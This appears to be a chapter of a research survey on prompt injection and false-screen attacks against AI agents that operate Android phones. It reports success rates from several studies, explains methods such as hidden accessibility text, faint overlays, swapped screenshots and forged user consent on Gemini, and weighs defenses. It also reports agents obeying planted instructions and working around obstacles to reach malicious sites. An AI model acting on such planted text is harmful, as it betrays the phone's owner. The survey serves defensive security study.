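The user's requests were ordinary, such as summarizing today's calendar or giving the contact details for "Mom". In eight of the nine attacks, the planted text was meant to make the agent open the phone's settings, look up the build number and include it in its answer. This is harmless, and it is easy to recognize because none of the requests called for it. Each combination of attack, model and configuration had five trials, for a total of 420 (340 for MobileRun and 80 for Mobile-Use). The table gives the share of trials in which the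 attack fully succeeded.

| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overlay in the app the agent was using | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Overlay from a different app | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hidden accessibility text | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
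| Description of a calendar event | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Grocery list in a notes app | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Notes field of a contact | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Stored guide to an app | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Average | 0.822 | 0.544 | 0.750 | 0.150 |

Instructions placed in the content the user had asked about generally worked better than those in notifications and overlays. The grocery list, the closest case to the dinner thread, presented the build number as one more item to collect, and MobileRun went to fetch it in nine out of ten trials with either model. An instruction seems harder to reject when it looks like part of the task than when it interrupts the task.

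To test hidden text, the researchers wrote an app that showed a harmless page but had an extra item in its accessibility tree that never appeared on screen. Someone watching the screen would have had no warning before the agent opened the settings. Mobile-Use with Qwen, the most resistant combination overall, completed this attack in two of five trials and started it in two more. An agent that works only from screenshots, as Gemini apparently does under Computer Control, would not receive such text.

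The ninth attack succeeded in all 20 trials. MobileRun keeps guides that explain how to operate particular apps, and in its reasoning mode it supplies them to the manager during planning. The researchers altered the Gmail guide to call for an unauthorized action, such as passing on what the agent had read. This text reaches the model as advice on how to carry out its task, with little to mark it as untrustworthy. The attacker must first change one of the agent's stored files, which is much harder than sending a message. But the app-wide guidance that developers can supply with AppFunctions plays a similar role, and a hostile developer could write malicious instructions there directly.

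Deivasigamani and colleagues also counted two earlier stages of failure. In the first, the agent adopts the planted instruction in its reasoning or plan. In the second, it takes at least one step toward the attacker's goal.

| Framework and model | Instruction influenced the agent | Agent took an unauthorized action | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 0.922 | 0.889 | 0.822 |
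| MobileRun, Qwen | 0.578 | 0.561 | 0.544 |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.150 |

Once an instruction had influenced MobileRun, the agent nearly always completed the attack. Mobile-Use with Qwen stopped short more often, but it still adopted the instruction in about a third of trials, and some of its failures to finish may not have been due to caution. An attack that required only a single tap on "Save" would have succeeded as soon as the agent started on it. The influence figures in the first column are the least certain, because the researchers judged influence from the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined its choice.

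### Screenshots, frameworks and five trials

Adding screenshots, which could let the model notice text that is in the accessibility tree but not in the picture, had mixed results. For Gemma, the average success rate rose slightly in direct mode, from 0.85 to 0.90, but fell from 0.89 to 0.62 in reasoning mode. For Qwen, it fell from 0.55 to 0.43 in direct mode and from 0.58 to 0.51 in reasoning mode.

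Most of Gemma's improvement came from notifications and overlays. Gemma with screenshots failed all ten hidden-text trials, even though comparing the two sources should have helped most there. The framework included no instruction to compare them, and Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest having software do it. This could catch hidden text, but not a visible instruction in a calendar entry.

The experiment doesn't establish that either framework is safer than the other. Mobile-Use has considerably better averages than MobileRun, but only MobileRun faced the ninth attack. Without that attack, MobileRun's average falls from 0.822 to 0.80 with Gemma and from 0.544 to 0.49 with Qwen, still above Mobile-Use's 0.75 and 0.15. The version of MobileRun most similar to Mobile-Use, which plans in stages and sees screenshots, averages about 0.58 with Gemma and 0.45 with Qwen on the eight shared attacks.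 That is better than Mobile-Use with Gemma but worse with Qwen. Qwen did better than Gemma in both frameworks and in every configuration.

Five trials can show that an attack works, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it works, and zero successes is weak evidence of safety. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time would still fail all five trials in about 8% of such experiments. Differences of one or two trials between cells are almost meaningless, including many of those between MobileRun with and without screenshots. Averages over 40 or 160 trials are more reliable. If Gemma and Qwen were equally resistant, it would be extremely unlikely for Mobile-Use to fail 30 times in 40 with Gemma and 6 times in 40 with Qwen.

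The trials within a cell repeat almost the same attack, so they reveal less about injection in general than the same number of different attacks would. The phones sometimes kept traces of earlier trials, such as an open settings page, which could have made the next attack easier to complete. A model that follows an injected instruction to look up a build number might still refuse to send money, although an agent that fails to detect that its task has changed may refuse very little.

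### A filter that read the text differently

Apple lets other developers' apps use the small language model built into its operating systems, and as far as outsiders can tell, it filters everything that goes into or comes out of the model. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, describes how the company's researchers got past both the filters and the model's own training. They used a string that looks like gibberish to a person but steers the model, and they encoded text in a way that the filters didn't recognize. Across 100 random prompts, the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

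An attack counted as successful if the model produced the output the attacker wanted. RSAC warns that an attacker could also reach whatever data and functions the host app gives the model, such as fitness records, but the 76% doesn't measure that, and the tests didn't involve an agent operating a phone. The researchers reported the problem to Apple on October 15, 2025, and knew of no real attacks that used the method. Apple has since hardened its systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, so the 76% applied to older versions by the time AppleInsider covered the findings in April 2026.

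A filter protects a model only if both interpret the text the same way. The model is usually larger and can make sense of spellings, languages and encodings that a small, fast filter can't, so attackers can write text that only the model will understand.

### What the laboratories report

More recent models do better, at least in their developers' own tests, which AI companies publish in reports called system cards when they release new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports injection results separately for tool use, coding and computer use, and the results differ widely. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases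 without additional safeguards and in 57.1% with them. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card had no equivalent figures.

The model's resistance to prompt injection depends on its task, so a good score in one setting can't be assumed in another. Of these settings, using a computer through its interface is the closest to a phone agent's work. But none of the tests ran on a phone, where the model would work with different apps, a smaller display and, often, an accessibility tree.

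Anthropic tested its models against prompt injection in browsers, with and without additional safeguards. An adaptive automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without the safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 fell for 8.0% of the attacks it encountered, compared with 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An older set of safeguards reduced Opus 4.5's rate only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Better models and better detectors therefore both help, but the presence of a detector is little evidence of how well it works.

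In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded 3.70% of the time when the model used extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures apparently also come from browser tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's safeguards were in place.

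That is a large improvement on models that defended against 3 attacks in 50, and it weakens the claim that models can never learn the distinction well enough to matter. But in the same test without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 29.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.93%, so a user can't assume that a newer or more capable model is safer. Extended thinking also made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable, raising its rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. The developer ran these tests on its own models, and a zero in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The Decoder adds that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

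### When the attacker can adapt and try again

Defenses that stop a fixed set of attacks generally do much worse against attackers who can study them and adapt. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on phones, using 83 attacks in 12 apps. Ready-made attack texts succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.8% of cases. When software revised the text in response to the agent's behavior, with up to 15 tries per task, the success rate rose to 85.1%. Against a small model designed to run on the phone, the rate rose from 34.5% to the same 85.1%. Almost half of the attacks used fake dialogs, but the pattern was similar for ordinary text in messages and posts, where the success rate against Gemini rose from 10.6% to 81.8%.

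When attacks aimed at stealing information or adding an extra action succeeded on tasks Gemini could normally complete, Gemini also finished the user's task 68.1% of the time, so the user might well not have noticed the attack.

Jin and colleagues give another reason to distrust low rates from fixed tests. Agents may take different routes through the same task, and one that never opens the page with the planted text is counted as safe. A less capable agent can therefore look more secure because it gets lost more often. When an expert chose in advance where to plant the text, Gemini did not reach it in 13.3% of tasks, and the small model did not reach it in 22.9%.

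Their attacker had an advantage because he could run the agent on the user's exact task and watch every step. A stranger can't do this on someone else's phone, but he can buy the same phone and practice on similar tasks. They also tested the Gemini model alone, without the confirmations and other safeguards that Google's phone assistant adds, so the 85.1% is not an estimate of how often that product would fail.

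Repeating an attack raises the attacker's chance of success, even if he never adapts it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the attacker has an almost 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63% chance within a hundred. Cutting *p* to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance to a thousand, which may be no obstacle if each one is as easy as sending a text message.

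Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Some situations are evidently much harder to exploit than others, and an attacker who has failed many times in one of them will probably fail again. The formula is therefore best treated as a pessimistic estimate for plain repetition.

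An attacker who learns from failed attempts can beat the defense. Jin and colleagues measured a 6.8% success rate for ready-made texts and 85.1% for an adaptive attacker. Much of that rise could have come from the extra tries alone, since fifteen independent tries at 6.8% would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

A phone owner may reasonably feel safe with an agent that obeys one planted instruction in a hundred, particularly if she seldom encounters any. But a tomato seller can plant an instruction in a single product description that every agent shopping for tomatoes reads. If 50,000 agents read it and each has a 1% chance of being misled, he can expect 500 orders on average, whether or not the agents' errors are independent. If the agents all run the same model, though, they are likely to succeed or fail together, so he might get no orders or many thousands.

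## Can an agent trust what the screen shows?

An attacker can mislead even a model that ignores every planted instruction by falsifying what the screen shows. Suppose a grocery order is set to go to a stranger's address, but another app has drawn the user's own address over it. An agent that checks the address before submitting the order will see the user's address and reasonably go ahead.

People fall for false screens too, but they see the screen differently from an agent. A user looking at the physical panel can't make out extremely faint text or see anything under the phone's casing. She also watches continuously and remembers what she just tapped, so a login page that appears for no reason may make her suspicious. The agent usually gets one still image per step, and the model processes all of it, including details a person couldn't see. The screen can change after the agent captures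 the image and before it taps.

A screenshot can show content from several apps. Android builds the display from separate windows, with overlays on top, and a screenshot flattens them into one picture that doesn't record which app drew which part. An agent that reads the accessibility tree has a similar problem, because another app's window can add entries to the tree. Some entries may never appear on the display, as in the hidden-text attack that Deivasigamani and colleagues tested.

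### Seven attacks on five frameworks

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested what a malicious app can do to an agent operating the same phone, using five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. In all five, the agent's software runs on a computer and operates the phone through ADB. The malicious app has no special control over Android and can't alter the agent's software.

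The researchers used a Google Pixel 4 and a Motorola Moto G100, and planned 20 trials of each attack on each framework. At least six of the seven attacks worked on each framework, and all seven worked on Mobile-Agent-v3.

| Attack | Permission the malicious app needs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the screen | Drawing over other apps | The model read the text | 18 to 20 of 20, depending on the model and the faintness |
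| Text in areas the casing hides | Drawing over other apps | The agent read the text | Worked on all five frameworks; no exact count given |
| False login page | Accessibility service | The agent tried to enter the login details | 20 of 20 on all five |
| Replaced screenshot | Writing to shared storage | The model read the added content | 19 or 20 of 20 on four; MobA resisted |
| Intercepting text on its way to the keyboard | None | The app captured the text | 20 of 20 on three; AppAgent and AppAgentX resisted |
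| Reading text as the agent enters it | Accessibility service | The app captured the text | 20 of 20 on all five |
| Running commands on the computer | Depends on how the attacker gets text to the model | A calculator program opened on the computer | 20 of 20 on four; Open-AutoGLM resisted |

In the first attack, the app covers the display with a nearly transparent window containing text. The window lets taps through, so the phone works normally. Zhang and colleagues tested six models with text at between 2% and 20% opacity. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time. AutoGLM's small phone model had the lowest score, 18 of 20, at 2% opacity.

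The claim that people would miss this text is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues took a threshold of about 5% opacity from research on human vision and had no human participants. Text at 20% opacity may well be visible to someone who looks for it, but there may be no one watching if the agent works on a virtual display.

The second attack relies on the shape of modern phone displays. They have rounded corners and often a camera cut-out, but Android composes a full rectangular image. An app can therefore put a short piece of text in the missing areas, where the user can't see it but the agent's screenshot includes it.

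Both attacks counted as successful if the model simply read the text. The faint text was a neutral sentence containing no instruction. The results show that an attacker can get text to the model without the user seeing it, but a model that resists planted instructions could still ignore it. Zhang and colleagues treat the wording of an effective instruction as a separate problem.

The false login page works without any planted instruction. The malicious app uses an accessibility service to detect when WeChat opens and immediately covers it with a copy of WeChat's login page. The researchers told each agent to log in, and every agent tried to log in on the false page in every trial. In the scenario they describe, the user has included her password in the request. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person might be more skeptical of an unexpected login page, which is plausible, but they didn't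 test people.

Whether another app can replace a screenshot depends on how the agent collects its images. Four of the frameworks have the phone save each screenshot as a file in storage that other apps can reach, then copy the file to the computer. On average, about a fifth of a second passes between saving and copying, which is long enough for another app to alter the file so that the model receives an image of a screen the phone never displayed.

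Two attacks steal what the agent types without changing what the screen shows. The first intercepts text from three of the frameworks, which send some or all of their text to a helper keyboard through a broadcast, a kind of message that any app on the phone can sign up to receive. The second uses an accessibility service to read text as it appears in a form, and works equally well on text a person types.

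The last attack moves from the phone to the computer. When the model generates text to type, the agent's software puts that text in a command for the phone. Four frameworks pass the whole command to the computer's command interpreter, which treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another. An attacker who can get the model to output those characters can run their own commands on the computer.

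Zhang and colleagues combined three of the attacks in one attack on AppAgent. The user had asked the agent to send Alice a WeChat message. The malicious app displayed a faint notice that led the agent to wait a few seconds between screenshots, and used the extra time to alter the next one. The agent then followed instructions in the altered image to type text that ran a harmless command on the computer. This attack required the model to follow planted text twice, so better resistance to injection could have stopped it. The paper presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

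### What the malicious app has to be allowed to do

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that a malicious app can run commands on the computer "even without any privilege permissions". This is accurate only if "privilege permissions" means the privileged permissions that a phone's maker grants. The only attack that needs no permission captures text and can't run commands. The combined attack on AppAgent needs permission to draw over other apps and to write to shared storage, and the user has to grant both. The introduction mentions only the storage permission, which may be enough because an altered screenshot can carry the attacker's text by itself.

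Attacks that use an accessibility service need the most powerful of these rights, which already lets an app read other apps' screens and press their buttons, whether or not the phone has an agent. The perfect scores therefore overstate how much danger these attacks add. The agent still makes theft easier, because it may type a password into a false page while the user is looking elsewhere. Attacks that need only an overlay are more worrying, because people routinely grant that right to apps with floating chat bubbles, and an overlay app can't normally read or operate the apps underneath.

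### Coding errors and problems with screen reading

Three of the seven attacks exploit ordinary coding errors, and for each, at least one of the five frameworks already had a safer method. MobA streams its screenshots directly to the computer and leaves no file to alter. AppAgent and AppAgentX don't broadcast the text they type. Open-AutoGLM encodes its text so that the computer can't run it as a command, but it sends the encoded text in an open broadcast that any app can decode.

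The repairs are well known. A developer can stream the image, address the text to one receiving app, and pass the model's text to the computer as a separate argument that the interpreter never treats as a command. Zhang and colleagues recommend all three. Their own results suggest that these three attacks do not exploit "fundamental architectural flaws", which is how they describe the vulnerabilities.

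The description fits the faint text and the false login page much better. Both work because the agent treats a screenshot as the true state of the phone, even though it can't verify from the screenshot who drew what is on the screen. Programmers can't fix this inside the agent without information from the operating system. Zhang and colleagues write that agents should rely on a trustworthy account of the phone's state from Android, and that Android doesn't yet provide one.

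Hidden corners are a less serious problem than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They say that software has no straightforward solution and call blanking out the corners a workaround. But Android gives apps the positions of the rounded corners and cut-outs, so the agent can blank out the same areas that the attacker uses. This should hide nothing the agent needs, because well-designed apps don't put buttons in those areas.

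Fixing the agent won't stop an accessibility service from reading typed text. The paper's listed remedy for this attack, separating memory and deleting temporary files, doesn't address it. The user has to avoid enabling the malicious service, or the agent has to avoid typing secrets.

All of this concerns frameworks that researchers and enthusiasts run from a computer. Zhang and colleagues count more than 37,000 GitHub stars for these frameworks, which indicates interest but doesn't show how many people use them on their own phones. They note that built-in phone assistants and iOS agents need separate study. iOS doesn't let apps draw over one another, so the first two attacks have no direct equivalent there.

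### False screens on a commercial phone

Before designing Aura, Zou and colleagues tested Doubao Mobile Assistant without access to its code. They present their results as individual cases with screenshots and don't report how often each attack works.

In the first case, Zou and colleagues installed counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail. When the user asked for either app, Doubao opened the counterfeit. They report that Doubao identifies apps by their icons, displayed names, package names or links, and doesn't check the developer's signature.

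In the second, the user asked Doubao to check a recent email, which contained a link that appeared to open a spreadsheet. Doubao tapped the link without checking the address. When the link failed to open inside the email app, Doubao copied the address, switched to a browser and opened it there. A person might have stopped when the link failed, but the agent treated the failure as an obstacle to the task and worked around it to reach a potentially malicious site.

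The third case is the most important for phones that give the agent its own display. Zou and colleagues installed an app with overlay and accessibility permissions. When the app detected Gmail opening on Doubao's virtual display, it showed a false notice about a slow connection, with a button to reload the message. The notice appeared only on the agent's display, so a user who opened Gmail herself would see nothing unusual.

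Doubao tapped the button and kept waiting for the email to load. The malicious app could redirect that tap to another action, such as confirming a subscription, the example Zou and colleagues give. Doubao had resisted all ten injection attacks in their benchmark test, but this button looked like a normal part of reading email, so a model trained to reject suspicious instructions would have little reason to refuse.

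This malicious app also had an accessibility service, so it could have pressed many buttons without Doubao's help. Still, the case shows that moving an agent to a virtual display doesn't by itself protect what the agent sees. It can even help the attacker, who can then deceive the agent without showing the user anything.

### Eleven attack types in 2025

Researchers had found many of the same weaknesses a year earlier. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eleven types of attack on five research frameworks and four unnamed commercial agents. They ran most attacks ten times per agent. The agents were vulnerable to 6.3 types on average, and AppAgent was vulnerable to the most, at eight. The research frameworks used GPT-4o, so the results on planted text are out of date, but the results that depend on how an agent observes the screen and taps may be less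 dated.

Transparent overlays placed over a button caught the taps of seven of the nine agents, nearly always in all ten trials. Pop-ups that appeared just before a tap also worked on seven. The researchers say in the introduction that both attacks defeated every agent, but their detailed results show that one commercial agent resisted both.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the attacks that worked best depended on how the agent read the screen. Using an extra window to disturb the structure that Android reports for the screen disrupted AutoDroid and DroidBot-GPT in all ten trials, and AppAgent in nine. All three rely on that structure. Mobile-Agent and its successor, which use only screenshots, were unaffected, but they were the easiest to fool with planted text on the display (nine and ten times out of ten) and with imitation buttons (seven and nine times). One commercial agent could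 use either images or the structure. Planted text misled it eight times out of ten when it used images and never when it used the structure, while disturbing the structure had roughly the opposite effect.

Agents could also be tricked into opening the wrong app. Three frameworks looked for an app's icon on the home screen, and they opened a counterfeit with the same icon every time. The four commercial agents ignored false icons because they opened apps by package name or through a link, but all four opened forged apps that used the expected name or claimed the expected link. To forge a package name, the researchers had to replace the genuine app, because Android doesn't allow two apps with the same one. That attack would therefore work mainly on someone who had never installed the real app or had been tricked into removing it.

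### Testing the remedies

Streaming screenshots through a private channel fully prevents another app from altering the image before it reaches the model, and adds little overhead. But it doesn't protect against a false window that was already on the display when the agent took the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues also suggest taking several screenshots in quick succession and checking that they match, but an attacker who can alter one screenshot file may be able to alter the others too.

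Checking an app's signature, as Google does with its list for Gemini, is the right defense against counterfeit apps. Aura's signed identity cards would serve the same purpose.

The agent should also check which app is in front before every tap. This could have exposed the false WeChat page, because that page belonged to a different app. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the app in front before and after each action. However, the check doesn't detect an ordinary overlay, because Android still treats the genuine app as the one in front. It also doesn't detect a phishing page that opens inside a genuine app.

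Comparing the accessibility tree with the screenshot should reveal text or buttons that appear in only one of them. Wu and colleagues added a check of this kind to Mobile-Agent-v2. The modified agent tied each action to matching elements in the tree and on the screen, compared the user's request more strictly with the displayed text, and inspected the screen again before acting.

| Attack on Mobile-Agent-v2 | Before | After |
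|---|---|---|
| Imitation buttons | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Counterfeit app icons | 10 of 10 | Failed |
| Planted text on the display | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Transparent overlay | 10 of 10 | Failed |
| Pop-up before the tap | 10 of 10 | Failed |

These are large improvements for a fairly simple change. But Wu and colleagues changed several things at once, tested their own defense, and don't report how often it interrupted ordinary tasks. False alarms seem likely, because photographs, maps and games often contain text that isn't in the accessibility tree. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the defense. Zou and colleagues placed their false notice in both the accessibility tree and the image on Doubao's display, so comparing the two would have shown no mismatch.

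Zhang and colleagues propose adjusting the contrast of screenshots so that faint text either becomes obvious or disappears. They call this partial protection. An attacker could choose a shade that survives the adjustment, and ordinary apps also use pale gray text that the agent may need.

It would be better to exclude overlays from the screenshot altogether. Google's *Class android.accessibilityservice.AccessibilityService* lists a function, added in Android 14, that lets an accessibility service capture a single window instead of the whole display. An agent that captured only the grocery app's window should avoid text that a separate overlay draws above it. Android 14 also added a function for attaching an overlay to a particular window, so developers would need to test whether such overlays appear in the capture.

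Leaving overlays out of what the agent sees also creates a risk if the agent still taps the display normally. It would see the real "Add to cart" button, but an overlay it couldn't see would receive the tap. To prevent this, Android would have to deliver the tap directly to the captured window, or refuse the tap when something else was in the way.

The strongest remedy is a display that no other app can draw on or change through an accessibility service. Only the operating system can provide such a display. It would stop the faint text, the hidden corners, the transparent overlay and the notice that deceived Doubao, so the model wouldn't have to detect them. The user would lose very little, because an agent buying tomatoes doesn't need to see her chat bubbles.

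Even this display would show whatever the grocery app shows, so a fake button in a seller's product photo or a dishonest advertisement would still reach the agent. Zhang and colleagues found that models can read text hidden in slight color differences, and suggest that someone could send such text in a picture through a messaging app. This attack wouldn't need a malicious app on the phone, but they don't report testing it from sender to agent, and messaging apps' image compression might destroy the hidden text.

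### What Google documents for Gemini

Gemini's virtual environment has several of these protections. Google's guide to Computer Control refers to a "secure background virtual display" but doesn't specify what other apps can do to it.

| Protection | Evidence for Gemini's environment |
|---|---|
| Private path for screenshots | Present in Android's source code |
| Check on the identity of the app | Documented, and Google's list includes certificates |
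| Other apps' pages kept off the display | Present in the source code as a stricter mode that can be switched on or off |
| Comparison of the tree with the image | Not documented |
| Overlays left out of screenshots | Not documented |
| Display closed to other apps' overlays and accessibility services | Not documented |

In Android code published by the e Foundation, a Computer Control session takes its screenshots from an image held in memory, so there is no file in shared storage for another app to replace. The session also has its own virtual touchscreen and keyboard, so the agent doesn't need the open broadcasts that leaked text from three of the research frameworks.

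The protection against counterfeit apps is also fairly strong. Google's *VirtualDeviceManager*, updated in September 2026, requires phones to refuse to automate any app that is missing from Google's current list, appears on a separate list of blocked apps, or lacks the user's consent. Phone makers may only tighten these rules. Only the phone's current default assistant can use the framework. Together with the certificates that Siddiqui found in the list of apps, these restrictions should prevent the simple substitution that worked on Doubao.

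In the code version utzcoz examined in March, a stricter mode allows only the apps named in the session to open pages on the virtual display. That would block a false login page from another app, or a link to a browser outside the session. An older mode blocks only the part of Android that handles permissions. The stricter mode was behind a feature flag, and the code alone isn't enough to determine which mode a particular phone uses.

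Utzcoz also found that Android rejects taps on its own consent dialogs when another window covers them. This check makes it harder for a malicious app to trick the user into approving automation, but it protects only those dialogs.

Overlays are the largest gap in the documentation. Android Authority and utzcoz both describe the session's display as "trusted", a technical label in Android that doesn't by itself mean other apps can't draw there. Utzcoz lists a setting against focus stealing among the measures that isolate the display, but focus determines where typed input goes, not which apps can draw on the screen. Google's Computer Control guide, its device rules and its May security announcement don't mention overlays or other apps' accessibility services.

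An ordinary overlay on the user's main screen probably doesn't appear in Gemini's screenshots, because Gemini captures a different display. The attack on Doubao, however, targeted the agent's display. Android 14, which added single-window capture, also lets accessibility services attach an overlay to a display of their choice. Google may well block this for Computer Control, but the published rules don't require it.

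Anyone with a supported phone could safely check part of this with a test app that has overlay and accessibility rights. While Gemini fills a grocery cart, the app would try to draw a colored square on every display it can find. If the square appeared in Gemini's live view, that would show that other apps can draw on the agent's display, and Google would need to prevent this before anyone relied on what the agent sees there.

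## Does asking the user to confirm stop a hijacked action?

A display that other apps can't alter would help the user as well as the agent, because every design so far leaves some serious actions for her to approve. Gemini leaves the payment page to her, Apple's system prompts her before risky function calls, and AOHP and Aura hold certain actions until she consents. If she approves hijacked actions as readily as legitimate ones, all of these designs provide less protection than they appear to.

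The value of her approval depends on what the confirmation shows her. It can show the model's account of what it will do, the app's own page, or the call that the operating system is about to carry out. In the grocery order, Gemini might display a message that the order is ready, and the app's checkout page might list the items above an address labeled "Home". But the pending call might replace the street address saved under that label. Only a confirmation that showed the call would reveal that the groceries were going to another house.

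### A "yes" to a question the user never heard

An attack on Gemini shows that a user's confirmation can mean little. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Or Yair, a researcher at the security company, manipulated Gemini's voice assistant on Android by sending messages to the phone. Gemini can read notifications aloud, and anyone who can send the user a text, WhatsApp or Slack message can write text that appears in them. When the user asked Gemini for her notifications, Yair's instructions entered the conversation along with the other notifications.

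Google already had a defense against this. Gemini refused to open a smart window when a planted instruction told it to after the user's next "yes" or "thanks". But Yair found by trial and error that the window did open if Gemini had first asked the user about it and she had said yes. He inferred that a security check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply and allowed the action if the reply made sense as consent.

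He therefore had Gemini ask for permission in a way the user wouldn't notice. In one version, Gemini asked the real question in a language she didn't understand, then asked a harmless one in English. In another, Gemini displayed the real question as link text, which it doesn't read aloud, and asked her out loud whether she was still there. A driver who hears only the harmless question will naturally say yes. The conversation then contained both a request and apparent consent, so Gemini opened the window.

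Yair used the same method to make Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read her recent messages. He also got Gemini to open a web address that redirected the phone to Zoom, which joined a meeting and streamed the user's video. Gemini followed the redirect without asking for confirmation. Another attack didn't need consent because Gemini only had to speak. It announced a false message as if one of the user's real contacts had sent it, taking the contact's name from her other notifications.

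SafeBreach reported the flaws on August 17, 2025. On November 14, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published the research on June 3, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. The fix makes it harder to get planted instructions past the classifier, but SafeBreach describes no change to how Gemini determines what a "yes" refers to, so instructions that got through might still exploit the same weakness.

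In an earlier 2025 paper, *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair planted instructions in Google Calendar invitations and got Gemini to open windows, turn on a boiler, delete calendar events, stream video over Zoom and leak emails. Some of the attacks waited for the user's next reply, so an ordinary "thanks" could open the window. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high or critical, and judged that countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

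Google later required that a reply make sense as consent, which was a reasonable improvement but made forged consent more useful to attackers. The calendar attacks had failed to change Gemini's long-term memory or schedule recurring actions, and Yair suspected that Google checked those features more strictly. Attackers could do both once the conversation seemed to contain the user's explicit agreement.

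### Asking only when the model detects a risk

Gemini appeared to ask for confirmation in Yair's attack, but a deceived agent may not ask at all. Open-AutoGLM, one of the five frameworks that Zhang and colleagues attacked with false screens, has a confirmation prompt, but according to The Hacker News, it appears only when the model judges an action to be sensitive. If planted text makes a new delivery address look like a routine part of filling the cart, the model probably won't judge it to be sensitive, and the user won't see the prompt.

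Even if the confirmation prompt appears, the model may write its wording. The model could ask the user to "confirm delivery details" because the attacker's text described the change that way, and the user would then be approving the attacker's description of the action.

A confirmation check is independent of the model only if it can work when the model fails. Suppose attackers deceive the model in 20 of 100 attempts. If a separate component detects three-quarters of the resulting address changes and the user refuses each time it asks her to confirm, five attempts succeed, whereas all 20 might if the deceived model decides whether to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent's software decide whether to ask based on what an action does, not on the model's judgment of a screen that an attacker may have altered.

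Like other rules on actions, a confirmation requirement is much easier to apply when the agent calls declared functions than when it taps the screen. Google says Gemini is designed to require confirmation before purchases, but doesn't explain which component recognizes a purchase. Such confirmation doesn't help when another app intercepts the text an agent types, as The Hacker News points out, because the theft isn't an agent action that the user could refuse.

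### Leaving the question to the app

The grocery app itself could ask the user to confirm, since its developer knows which actions are risky. For apps that give language models access to their features, Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, published on Android Developers, recommends a confirmation dialog in the app's own interface before a model deletes data, makes a purchase, sends a message or changes a critical setting. The app company's servers should also check every request and not rely on the model to decide what is allowed. Android Developers' guidance on prompt injection adds that a model should never directly start a sensitive action without the user's consent.

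This is good advice for a model that the developer builds into the app. But an outside agent working through the screen may be able to tap "Confirm" itself, and the grocery company would then record a confirmation that no person gave. The dialog protects the user only if it requires something the agent can't supply, or if the agent reliably stops and gives her control, as Gemini is supposed to do at payment.

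When she takes control, she sees a page probably designed for customers who filled in the form themselves. It may show the address in small type, or only as "Home", without indicating that it changed two minutes ago. The app can't warn her that the new address came from a stranger's message, because it never had access to that thread.

### How often people approve the wrong action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers were asked to approve or refuse requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken a limit the user had set. In the paper's main example, the user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary,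 so nothing in the request looks wrong.

Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the call, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but summarized in one statement how the earlier steps related to the pending action, with links to the evidence.

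| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Original instruction and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

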